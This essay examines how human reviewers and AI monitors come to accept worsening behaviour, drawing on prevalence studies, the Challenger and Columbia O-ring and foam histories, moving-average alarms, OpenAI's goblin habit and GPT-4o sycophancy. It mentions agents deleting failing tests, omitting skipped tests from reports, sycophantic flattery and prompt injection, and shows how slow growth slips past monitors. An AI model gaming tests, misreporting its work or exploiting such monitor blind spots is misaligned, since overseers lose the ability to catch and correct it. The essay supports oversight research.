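A team may also be good at spotting common problems but bad at spotting rare ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If most real flags concern copied answers and only one a year concerns an agent that has broken into somebody else's system, reviewers will get little practice at spotting the more serious problem.

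### Categories that widen

In 2018 another group of psychologists, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, reported what looks like the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share began to fall after 200 dots and ended at 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, the second group started calling dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue.

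The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the change was sudden instead of gradual. The researchers also asked some students to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some of these students a chance at a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. Judging by the regression coefficients, the bonus reduced the shift but did not remove it, while the instruction alone did not reduce it. When blue dots became more common, students called a narrower range of colours blue. The experiments were small, with between 21 and 91 participants each, but their results were consistent.

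The last of the seven studies most closely resembles a reviewer's job. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Something similar could happen to a team whose agents are improving. Suppose a developer fixes the cause of most of the serious problems. The reviewers now see few clear cases, so a vague progress report that nobody would have mentioned a year ago starts to look like deception. They demand as many explanations as before, and the monthly count of "serious problems" doesn't fall even though the agents have got better. Levari and colleagues suggest that institutions fighting social problems may fail to notice their own success for this reason.

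### What feedback does

When targets were rare, radiologists became stricter about what counted as one, while the students judging dots became more generous. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), including Wolfe, tried to reconcile the two findings in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They used the blue and purple dots again, and cut the share of dots from the blue end of the range from 50 to 10 per cent. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, with one exception.

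Their explanation depends on what people can observe about their own performance. Someone who gets no feedback still knows roughly how often they answer "yes". When targets become rare, they notice that they mostly answer "no", suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. Someone who gets feedback also sees their mistakes. When nearly everything is harmless, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter about answering "yes".

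The exception was people who had first done the shapes task with feedback. They kept their strict standard after the feedback stopped, and their category did not widen.

In more realistic tasks, removing feedback often removes the shift towards strictness without causing a shift towards leniency. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical experts and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells. When the abnormal cells were rare, both groups became stricter with feedback and changed little or not at all without it. Other researchers found the same pattern when people watched for hazards on a road. Fingerprint examiners also showed no shift in either direction without feedback.

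Knowing the base rate can have much the same effect as feedback. The radiologists in the mammogram study already knew that cancer is rare in screening, which probably made them strict. People seem most likely to widen a category when they don't know how rare the targets are and the category has no clear boundary, as with "blue" or "unethical".

### Reviewers who never learn whether they were right

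When a reviewer dismisses a flag, nobody normally investigates further, so the reviewer doesn't find out if the dismissal was a mistake. When the reviewer demands an explanation instead, an answer eventually comes back, and with a precision of 0.9 per cent it will often be that nothing was wrong. Because reviewers hear about their false alarms but hardly ever about their misses, they are likely to become stricter about what they escalate.

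A reviewer who gets no feedback on either kind of mistake may drift the other way, particularly if the instructions are to look for anything "concerning". Two reviewers on the same team could easily drift in opposite directions, one because colleagues have complained about pointless inquiries and the other because nobody has given any feedback.

One remedy is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. Airports do this by projecting images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the real displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on them. Adding 50 planted displays with feedback to 250 real ones helped the students find more of the real Ts, with hardly any false alarms.

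The planted cases have to look like the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Planting twenty transcripts of agents copying old fixes may therefore do little to help a reviewer recognise an agent that is hiding its mistakes. Becker and colleagues also concluded that the planted cases helped by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

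Planted cases take up time that reviewers could spend on real flags. In the running example, if 480 of the 9,600 sessions they read each month were planted, they would read 480 fewer real flags, which would contain about four serious problems. Reviewers who normally missed 30 per cent of the real problems they read would still catch as many as before if the planted cases lowered that rate to about 26 per cent. The organisation would also learn its reviewers' miss rate, which it can't otherwise see.

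To check whether the category is widening, the organisation can plant borderline cases that the team judged a year earlier and see whether the team still gives the same answers. Planted bad cases won't show this.

### Whether AI monitors drift too

Software does most of the reading, so the same questions arise about monitors, but there is much less evidence. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), trained a tiny recurrent neural network, a model that carries some information from one item in a sequence to the next, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into high and low. The two were about equally common in the first 500 examples, but only a tenth of the last 500 were high. When high numbers were rare in the test too, the network found only 61 per cent of them, although 99 per cent of the numbers it called high really were. Unlike Levari's students, who had become too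 generous, the network had become too strict about calling numbers high.

Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to make a category widen. But their network learned from correct answers, which are a form of feedback, and people who get feedback become stricter too, so the network may differ from people less than it seems to. Results from such a small network are also weak evidence about modern language models.

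*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) tested three real language models, all small enough to run on a laptop. Each model repeated the same tool call, which failed at rates from one in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain every failure immediately, their explanations were longest, averaging 28 words, when one call in twenty failed. The average was 17 to 19 words at the three lowest failure rates. Random sampling had produced no failures at those rates, so Mao had to force some, and this yielded only 72 usable sets of runs.

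Mao also found that the models differed in whether they recognised the same failure as anomalous, mostly when nobody had asked them about it. Mao treats this as separate from how fully a model explains a failure. A monitor might therefore describe an event accurately in its summary without flagging it as unusual, and a person who read only the flags would miss it. The samples are far too small to estimate how often this happens, and these models were doing the task themselves, not monitoring another agent.

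*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier answers affect later ones when a language model judges many items in one conversation, as companies often arrange to save money. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for use, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of answers that were 90 per cent "yes" or 90 per cent "no". The earlier answers shifted the next one towards the majority answer by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much when the model was unsure to begin with. The effect was as large after five earlier answers as after fifty.

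A monitor that has just cleared a long run of harmless sessions would therefore be slightly more likely to clear the next one, a bias in the same direction as the low-prevalence effect in people. The size of the bias may depend on the wording of the question, since runs of "no" had about one and a half times the effect of runs of "yes". A monitor that clears sessions by answering "no" to "Is this a problem?" could be more biased than one that answers "yes" to "Is this acceptable?". Temkit couldn't fully separate the effect of the word from the effect of its meaning. About 7 per cent of the models' responses also could not be classified as yes or no, and on the least favourable assumption about them the whole effect nearly disappears.

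*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) reports the opposite pattern to Temkit's. Three models each judged the same 30 research proposals 200 times in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that came right after an acceptance, and the other two models behaved similarly. Part of that gap may come from the design. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so each acceptance left one fewer acceptable proposal among those still to come. This could produce a gap of up to 3.4 points even if a judge always gave each proposal the same verdict, which leaves at least 3 points unexplained.

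The direction of the drift is therefore uncertain, but there is better evidence that a judge's verdict on one item can depend on the others it reads. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models judge the same items in random batches of 25. When they reshuffled the batches, 11 to 22 per cent of decisions changed on two tasks, judging harmful comments and grading short answers. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6 to 15 per cent changed. The models' overall agreement with human labels barely changed, so an organisation that checked only the average would have missed the problem. On an easy task, judging whether reviews were favourable, fewer than 4 per cent of decisions changed.

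Repeating the check does not fully solve this. Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict on each item from fifteen random batches, and in 8 to 18 per cent of cases it still differed from the verdict when the item was judged alone. Batching had shifted some verdicts consistently, and a majority vote can't correct an error that appears in most of the batches.

Judges can also be too rigid. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most of the safety judges it tested kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples when given new information about the context. They changed their verdicts more often on samples with unusual wording. A monitor's verdict could therefore shift because of the last few sessions it read, yet stay the same when a note explains that a user had authorised the command.

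Unlike Levari's experiments, those with batches or long conversations didn't make bad items rarer partway through, so they don't show whether a monitor counts more or fewer things as problems when problems become rare. An organisation could find out by giving its monitor the same borderline cases after different runs of harmless sessions.

An organisation can clear an AI monitor's memory of earlier items, which it can't do with a human reviewer. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item, and Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Most of the extra computation comes from rereading the same instructions for each item, and a system can avoid much of it by storing the processed instructions and reusing them. Fresh conversations won't help if the organisation trains the monitor on its reviewers' past decisions, because the monitor will then learn whatever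 standard the reviewers had drifted to.

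## How repeated deviations come to be accepted

A reviewer's standard can drift without anyone deciding to change it. An organisation can also lower its standard through a series of deliberate decisions that each seem reasonable to the people making them. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the loss of two space shuttles partly to this process, which she calls the *normalization of deviance*. People find a departure from a standard, study it, decide it is acceptable, and then judge the next departure against the last one they accepted.

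### Challenger's O-rings

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. By that standard, any burnt ring meant the design was not working.

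After the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, NASA found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring in a booster joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the first such damage NASA found, and it remained the worst on a primary O-ring in that type of joint on any recovered booster. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight.

Tests then showed that the backup ring might lose its seal as the joint flexed under pressure. In December 1982 NASA put the joint in its most serious category, for parts that have no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but extreme cases, and long afterwards some documents still described the joint as having a backup.

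In February 1984 a shuttle came back with damage in two joints. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that an O-ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Based on that margin, NASA approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The standard had moved from allowing no contact with hot gas to allowing up to 0.090 inches of erosion.

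From then on, a damaged ring could count as evidence that the boosters were behaving as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's growing record of accepted damage to "an elastic waistband". The Board found the same pattern in the years before Columbia's last flight, when foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle. NASA eventually classed the foam strikes as "in-family", meaning they fell within its engineers' past experience.

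The damage to the O-rings also became more frequent. NASA found one damaged ring in this type of joint in the first nine flights, but more than half of the later flights had some erosion or leakage there. One likely cause was NASA's own safety check, in which technicians tested each joint for leaks with compressed air. When they raised the pressure, the air probably blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas.

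In January 1985, after three nights of unprecedented cold on the launch pad, gas got past a primary O-ring on a space shuttle and reached the backup. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return, so collecting better temperature data remained a low priority. According to the Presidential Commission, gas eroded a backup ring on a flight that April, which led to a formal launch constraint in July. The shuttles kept flying, and in the month before Challenger's launch, NASA closed the O-ring problem in its reporting system.

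*NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes the telephone conference on the night before the launch. The forecast was for freezing weather, and for the first time Thiokol recommended not launching. But its engineers had to argue from the same data they had used to support earlier launches. Gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine their case against launching in the cold. After NASA questioned them, Thiokol's senior managers reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement.

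### People who followed the rules

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. According to Aerossurance, she closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that they were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". The waivers, for example, followed a formal procedure, though the Commission had thought they recklessly set aside requirements. Following procedure even made the danger harder to see. Vaughan writes that NASA's staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules.

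The evidence also reached the engineers in a misleading order. A flight with damaged rings was often followed by one with little or no damage, which convinced them that their latest fix had worked. The worst incidents happened in conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so common that it seemed routine. NASA halted flights for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, when the threat to the shuttle was obvious, so its staff were not simply indifferent to danger.

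The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that in both cases engineers "understood what was happening, but they never understood why". In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator had ordered a formal review of the joints, and NASA had told Thiokol to find the cause of the erosion. Thiokol sent a plan for the work in May, but its final response came 15 months later, after eight more flights. Because NASA kept flying while it waited, its request was not a demand for explanation.

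*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the Board's report, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. The Presidential Commission was harsher on NASA's managers, and found that they had minimised the joint problem in briefings. It also showed that not everyone had come to accept the damage. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote in 1977 that leaving the joint design unchanged would be "unacceptable", and he and his colleagues kept objecting for years. Vaughan's account explains why the people who approved the flights felt safe, but the objectors also lost for other reasons, including the schedule, the budget and the managers' authority over the engineers.

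### Near misses that look like successes

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in failure but did not, partly through luck. A flight on which gas got past the first of two seals was a near miss, but NASA recorded it as a success.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people make this mistake in general. In their first study, participants read about a project manager's decisions on a mission that succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure, then rated the manager. They rated the manager about as highly after a narrow escape as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so the result does not depend on inexperience.

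The next experiments tested whether near misses affect what people do. Participants managed the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures, but only one group read a closing paragraph about earlier near misses. People with the near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

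They did so because they felt safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this feeling from a calculated probability, and their analysis suggests that near misses reduced people's sense of risk without necessarily lowering the probability they would calculate. The effect is therefore hard to detect by asking for a probability. A reviewer might correctly say that a behaviour causes harm one time in 200 and still accept it because the last dozen cases turned out well.

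In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate danger when they interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur. Design World reports that a study of uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010 found that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency.

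### Why the second occurrence seems more normal

Norm theory holds that people judge an event against the similar events it calls to mind, which suggests how a deviation can start to seem normal after happening just once. Kahneman and Miller imagine a diner who sees a guest at the next table taste the soup and wince. If a second guest then tastes the soup and stifles a cry, the diner is not surprised, even without having predicted the cry, because it brings the first guest to mind and seems to make sense.

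An unusual event makes a second one like it seem less strange, even if nobody has explained the first. An observer who sees someone wince after tasting soup does not know whether it was too hot, too salty or poisoned, but still finds a second wince less strange than the first.

People also find it hard to exclude an example once it has come to mind. Kahneman and Miller cite a 1956 study by Parducci in which people judged a series of items. They adjusted their judgements quickly when he told them that the series would now include more extreme items, but hardly at all when he told them that it would no longer include some of the earlier ones.

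Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, and the team later learns that a broken test environment was the cause. The team lead tells reviewers to disregard the case. If the same asymmetry applies, they will still be less surprised the next time an agent deletes a failing test, even though the environment now works, so the old explanation no longer fits. A written rule requiring an explanation for every deleted test would apply however surprised they were.

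### How little a run of good luck proves

The shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before the Challenger accident. Vaughan reports that this record strengthened NASA's belief that the shuttle was ready for routine use, although 24 safe flights are weak statistical evidence of safety.

Suppose each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance that *n* flights in a row are all safe is

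(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 0.05, so that a run of luck this good would happen only one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 24 flights, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5 per cent (11.7 per cent without the approximation). A shuttle with a one-in-eight chance of disaster on every flight would still complete 24 safe flights about 4 per cent of the time. The real risk may have been much lower, but the launch record alone could not show that.

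The record gives even less evidence about flying with damaged O-rings. The Presidential Commission's list of anomalies shows erosion or leakage on 12 of the 24 flights. Only those flights tested whether the shuttle could survive the damage, so the limit rises to 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. There was no relevant record for Challenger's last launch, because the joint temperature was 31°F and the coldest on any earlier flight had been 53°F.

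Software can build up a much longer record. In the earlier example, an agent failed to mention skipped tests in 340 reports. If none of those omissions did any harm, the risk per omission is probably below 0.9 per cent. An organisation whose agents made 10,000 such omissions a month could still have up to 90 harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If nobody checked whether the untested code later failed, some of the 340 omissions may have done harm that went unnoticed.

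### A baseline that follows the behaviour

A monitor can lower a standard without anyone making a decision. Suppose one tracks how often a behaviour appears in a model's outputs and compares each week with a moving average. After each week it updates the average:

new average = 0.2 × newest week + 0.8 × old average

The monitor sounds an alarm if a week's rate is more than 1.5 times the average as of the previous week. This design seems sensible because the baseline adjusts when people start using the model for different work, and old data gradually stops counting.

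Now suppose the behaviour starts at 1 per cent of outputs, which is also the starting average, and grows by 5 per cent a week.

| Week | Share of outputs | Moving average the week before | Ratio to moving average | Ratio to fixed 1% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 1.00% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 1.55% | 1.27% | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| 26 | 3.56% | 2.85% | 1.25 | 3.56 |
| 52 | 12.64% | 10.11% | 1.25 | 12.64 |

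The same rule triggers an alarm in week nine if the baseline is fixed at 1 per cent, but it never does with the moving average, although the behaviour is more than twelve times as common by the end of the year. The average rises a few weeks behind the behaviour, so the ratio between them stops growing.

If the behaviour grows by a fraction *g* each week and the newest week has a weight of *w*, the ratio settles at

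1 + g ÷ w

Here that is 1 + 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 1.25. To reach 1.5, the behaviour would have to grow by more than 10 per cent a week. At 9 per cent a week, it could go from 1 to 88 per cent of outputs in a year without setting off the alarm.

Giving the newest week less weight helps. With a weight of 0.05, the alarm in the example would sound in week 11, only two weeks later than with the fixed baseline. But any moving average will miss growth that is slow enough. At this weight, the monitor would never catch a behaviour that grew by 2 per cent a week, which the fixed baseline would catch in week 21.

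Comparing each new version of a model only with the previous version has the same weakness. If a developer allows each release to show a habit up to 40 per cent more often than the last, the habit could become more than five times as common over five releases and pass every check.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more often from one version to the next. No failing evaluation or sudden jump in a training measurement revealed the problem, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could seem charming.

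After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. An alert set at 1.5 times the earlier level would have flagged both increases, if anyone had thought to count those words beforehand. OpenAI saw the figures but did not find them especially alarming.

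A few months later, users and staff noticed an even bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which partly explained the habit. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that setting.

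OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Investigators used the coding agent Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

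This did not explain the goblins in ordinary answers, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. The investigators therefore tracked both kinds of answer during training. Creatures became more common in both, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy answers to the ordinary ones.

Such a habit can then grow stronger if developers include the model's earlier answers in the examples they use to train it further, because the new training data will contain the rewarded quirk. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

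OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. The model used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The comparison of rewards and the parallel rise both suggest that the Nerdy training was the cause, but OpenAI reports no model trained without the reward, which would be the most direct test. The case also differs from Challenger because nobody had a rule against goblins and no committee approved them. Still, in November OpenAI had measured a change without knowing its cause or seeing any sign of harm, and the habit continued into two more models. The delay did little harm in this case,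 but if the same reward had favoured flattering users or leaving out bad news, each answer might have looked just as harmless at first.

### Trusting output because it worked last time

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that AI companies are normalising more than a verbal habit. His essay, which Willison (2025) quotes and endorses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, starts from the fact that language models do not reliably follow instructions or keep track of their context, especially when an attacker is involved. In *prompt injection*, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads the text may follow them.

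Companies nevertheless let models' output trigger actions with real consequences, and usually nothing bad happens. According to Rehberger, companies then become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison had long worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a widely reported financial loss.

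The Codex users who got tired of approving routine actions and switched to a mode without approvals fit this description. The harmless actions they had seen came mostly from ordinary work. The 3 ÷ *n* limit applies only if future cases resemble past ones, and attackers do not choose their targets or timing at random. After a thousand safe sessions with no attacker present, users would still know almost nothing about the risk from an attack.

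Willison says normalization of deviance happens when organisations get away with ignoring safety protocols. Vaughan's case was more troubling, because NASA's staff approved the damage by following their protocols. An AI company could similarly require a safety review for every new permission it gives an agent, and approve each one because the last caused no trouble. Rehberger's argument is also only an analogy, so it does not show how many companies have relaxed their checks, or how many of them had good reasons.

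### When it is reasonable to ignore a flag

When nearly every flag is a false alarm, reviewers who treated each one as an emergency would soon be useless. If a reviewer has investigated 500 flags raised because an AI read the git history, and found nothing wrong, it is reasonable to take the next one less seriously. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, where *n* is the number of flags investigated, probably fewer than 0.6 per cent of such flags are real problems.

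A reviewer who knows why a behaviour occurs can tell when the reason for accepting it no longer applies. Suppose the team finds that agents read the history because the project's instructions tell them to. It removes that line from a few test sessions, and the agents stop. The team can now accept the behaviour for a known reason, which would no longer apply if, for example, an agent read the history on a project without the instruction. If the team knows only that nothing bad has happened in 500 cases, it can't tell which future case will be different.

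People can mistake a partial explanation for a known cause. Thiokol's engineers attributed the damage to hot gas reaching the rings through holes in the putty, and they had calculated the most damage it could do. But this explanation did not cover how a ring would behave in the cold, which nobody had tested. An explanation is a safe basis for accepting a behaviour only in the conditions it covers, so the people relying on it need to write those conditions down.

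For trivial behaviour, the absence of harm may be reason enough to accept it without an explanation. Finding a cause takes work, and a team that insisted on one for every strange phrase would have no time for anything else. The team should still record that it is relying on continued good luck, and limit how far the behaviour can grow before someone looks again. Once OpenAI had traced the goblins, it could be relaxed about them, and it published a command that lets Codex users turn off the instruction suppressing them.

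### Keeping the standard in place

The first safeguard is a fixed reference point. A monitor can keep its moving average to catch sudden jumps while also comparing each week with a baseline that doesn't update automatically. To track changes in a model's habits, the developer can compare every release with an early version as well as the previous one. A fixed baseline will raise false alarms when the work itself changes. Someone should then replace it, but only after finding out why the rate changed.

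*Expiry dates* do the same for exemptions. If a team decides that agents may skip tests that need an unavailable database, the exemption could last three months and cover only that project, that agent and up to 2 per cent of sessions. It should also end early if the model or the task changes. Anyone who wants to renew it has to give a reason, and "no problems so far" should not be enough for anything that could do serious harm. Reviewing renewals takes time, so a team with hundreds of exemptions may need to give the trivial ones much longer terms.

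The team should also keep *a record of every raised threshold*, with the old value, the new value, the evidence and the name of the person who approved it. Five increases of 20 per cent can each look minor, but together they make a threshold about two and a half times as high. A reviewer can see this only if all five are recorded in one place. NASA's documents were inconsistent about whether the O-rings had a backup, and its problem-tracking system at first left out the 1981 erosion. Vaughan also notes the Commission's finding that the system let flights continue without any record of waivers or launch constraints.

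After Challenger, NASA began logging all anomalies and analysing trends, and it let more engineers into the final reviews. Yet by the time Columbia was lost seventeen years later, NASA had accepted foam strikes in much the same way. Vaughan attributes this partly to budget cuts and schedule pressure that the reforms did not address. Another reason was that senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, and NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests. An AI developer with the same arrangement could record every decision accurately and still make bad ones. Someone outside the team that wants an exemption should therefore be able to read the original transcripts, repeat the sessions and refuse the exemption.

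Fixed baselines are limited too, because they show only what has changed since they were set. In the weekly example, the alarm would show that the behaviour had grown beyond 1 per cent of outputs, but it would not prompt anyone to ask why the behaviour occurred at all.

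## When the usual behaviour is the problem

A fixed baseline catches a behaviour only if that behaviour used to be rarer. Suppose the behaviour in the weekly example had made up 12.64 per cent of outputs every week since the model's first day. Its ratio to either baseline would always be 1.00, so neither alarm would sound.

Better tuning cannot fix this, because a trigger based on deviation responds only to the difference between a behaviour's rate and its baseline. If the baseline is the model's own past, a fault the model has always had produces no difference, whether it occurs 1 per cent or 90 per cent of the time. Comparing models also fails when they all share the fault, as in the earlier example of three models that all copied from the git history.

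Drift is easier to deal with than a fault that was there from the start, because the overseer can go back to an earlier record. NASA's original standard allowed no hot gas to touch the O-rings, and OpenAI's older models seldom mentioned goblins. If the fault was always there, every earlier record includes it, so the overseer needs a baseline from outside the systems being compared.

### Models that take the user's side

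*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. According to the radio station WYSU (2026), the computer scientist Myra Cheng began studying it after some students said that AI quickly appeared to take their side, which seemed to her different from how a person might respond.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from seven developers. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and gave the same requests to the models. A language model then labelled each answer according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. The *action endorsement rate* is

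endorsing answers ÷ (endorsing answers + answers that explicitly did not endorse)

The rate was 39 per cent for the human answers and between 77 and 94 per cent for the models. GPT-5, at 90.9 per cent, was the median of the 11 models. The table compares GPT-5 with three baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline's endorsement rate | GPT-5's difference from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model | 91.3% | −0.4 points |
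| Average of the other ten models | 87.0% | +3.9 points |
| People | 39.1% | +51.8 points |

An overseer who compared GPT-5 only with other models would have had no reason to ask about its behaviour. A monitor looking for outliers would have picked out Mistral-7B, which had the lowest rate and behaved most like people.

The version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. On the advice questions, the gap is about 48 percentage points, so the models' average rate was more than twice the human one, although readers could easily take the 49 per cent for a ratio.

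The size of the gap depends on whether one counts answers that took no explicit position. The rate excludes these answers, which made up more than half of every model's answers and about two-thirds of the human ones. Across all answers, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time and people did so 12 per cent of the time, while Mistral-7B and Qwen did so about as often as people.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The Reddit answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

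The human rate of clearing authors is zero here only because of how the researchers chose the posts. An impartial judge would sometimes disagree with Reddit, but would be unlikely to do so half the time. Cheng and colleagues also report that the result held up with other baselines, such as the judgements of paid online workers.

A third set contained 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed 47 per cent of these statements, ranging from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. Comparing the models would have given overseers a reason to question DeepSeek's rate, but it could not have shown whether Qwen's 22 per cent was acceptable.

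### Why users don't report it

Three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants, suggest that users are unlikely to notice constant agreement and complain about it. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable.

People who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In their written comments afterwards, participants were about equally likely to call either model objective or unbiased (7 and 8 per cent).

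The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. Either way, a developer that relied on users' ratings would have scored the agreeable model higher.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before release. The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an *A/B test*, which compares how two groups respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

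Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No tester explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published specification discouraged the behaviour, but none of its release tests measured it.

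OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' vague unease, and it released the update because users had responded well. The testers had in effect given a warning, but nobody delayed the release to find out why the model felt off. OpenAI later said that releasing it was "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

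According to the second post, the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test could not correct for this because it also measured what users liked.

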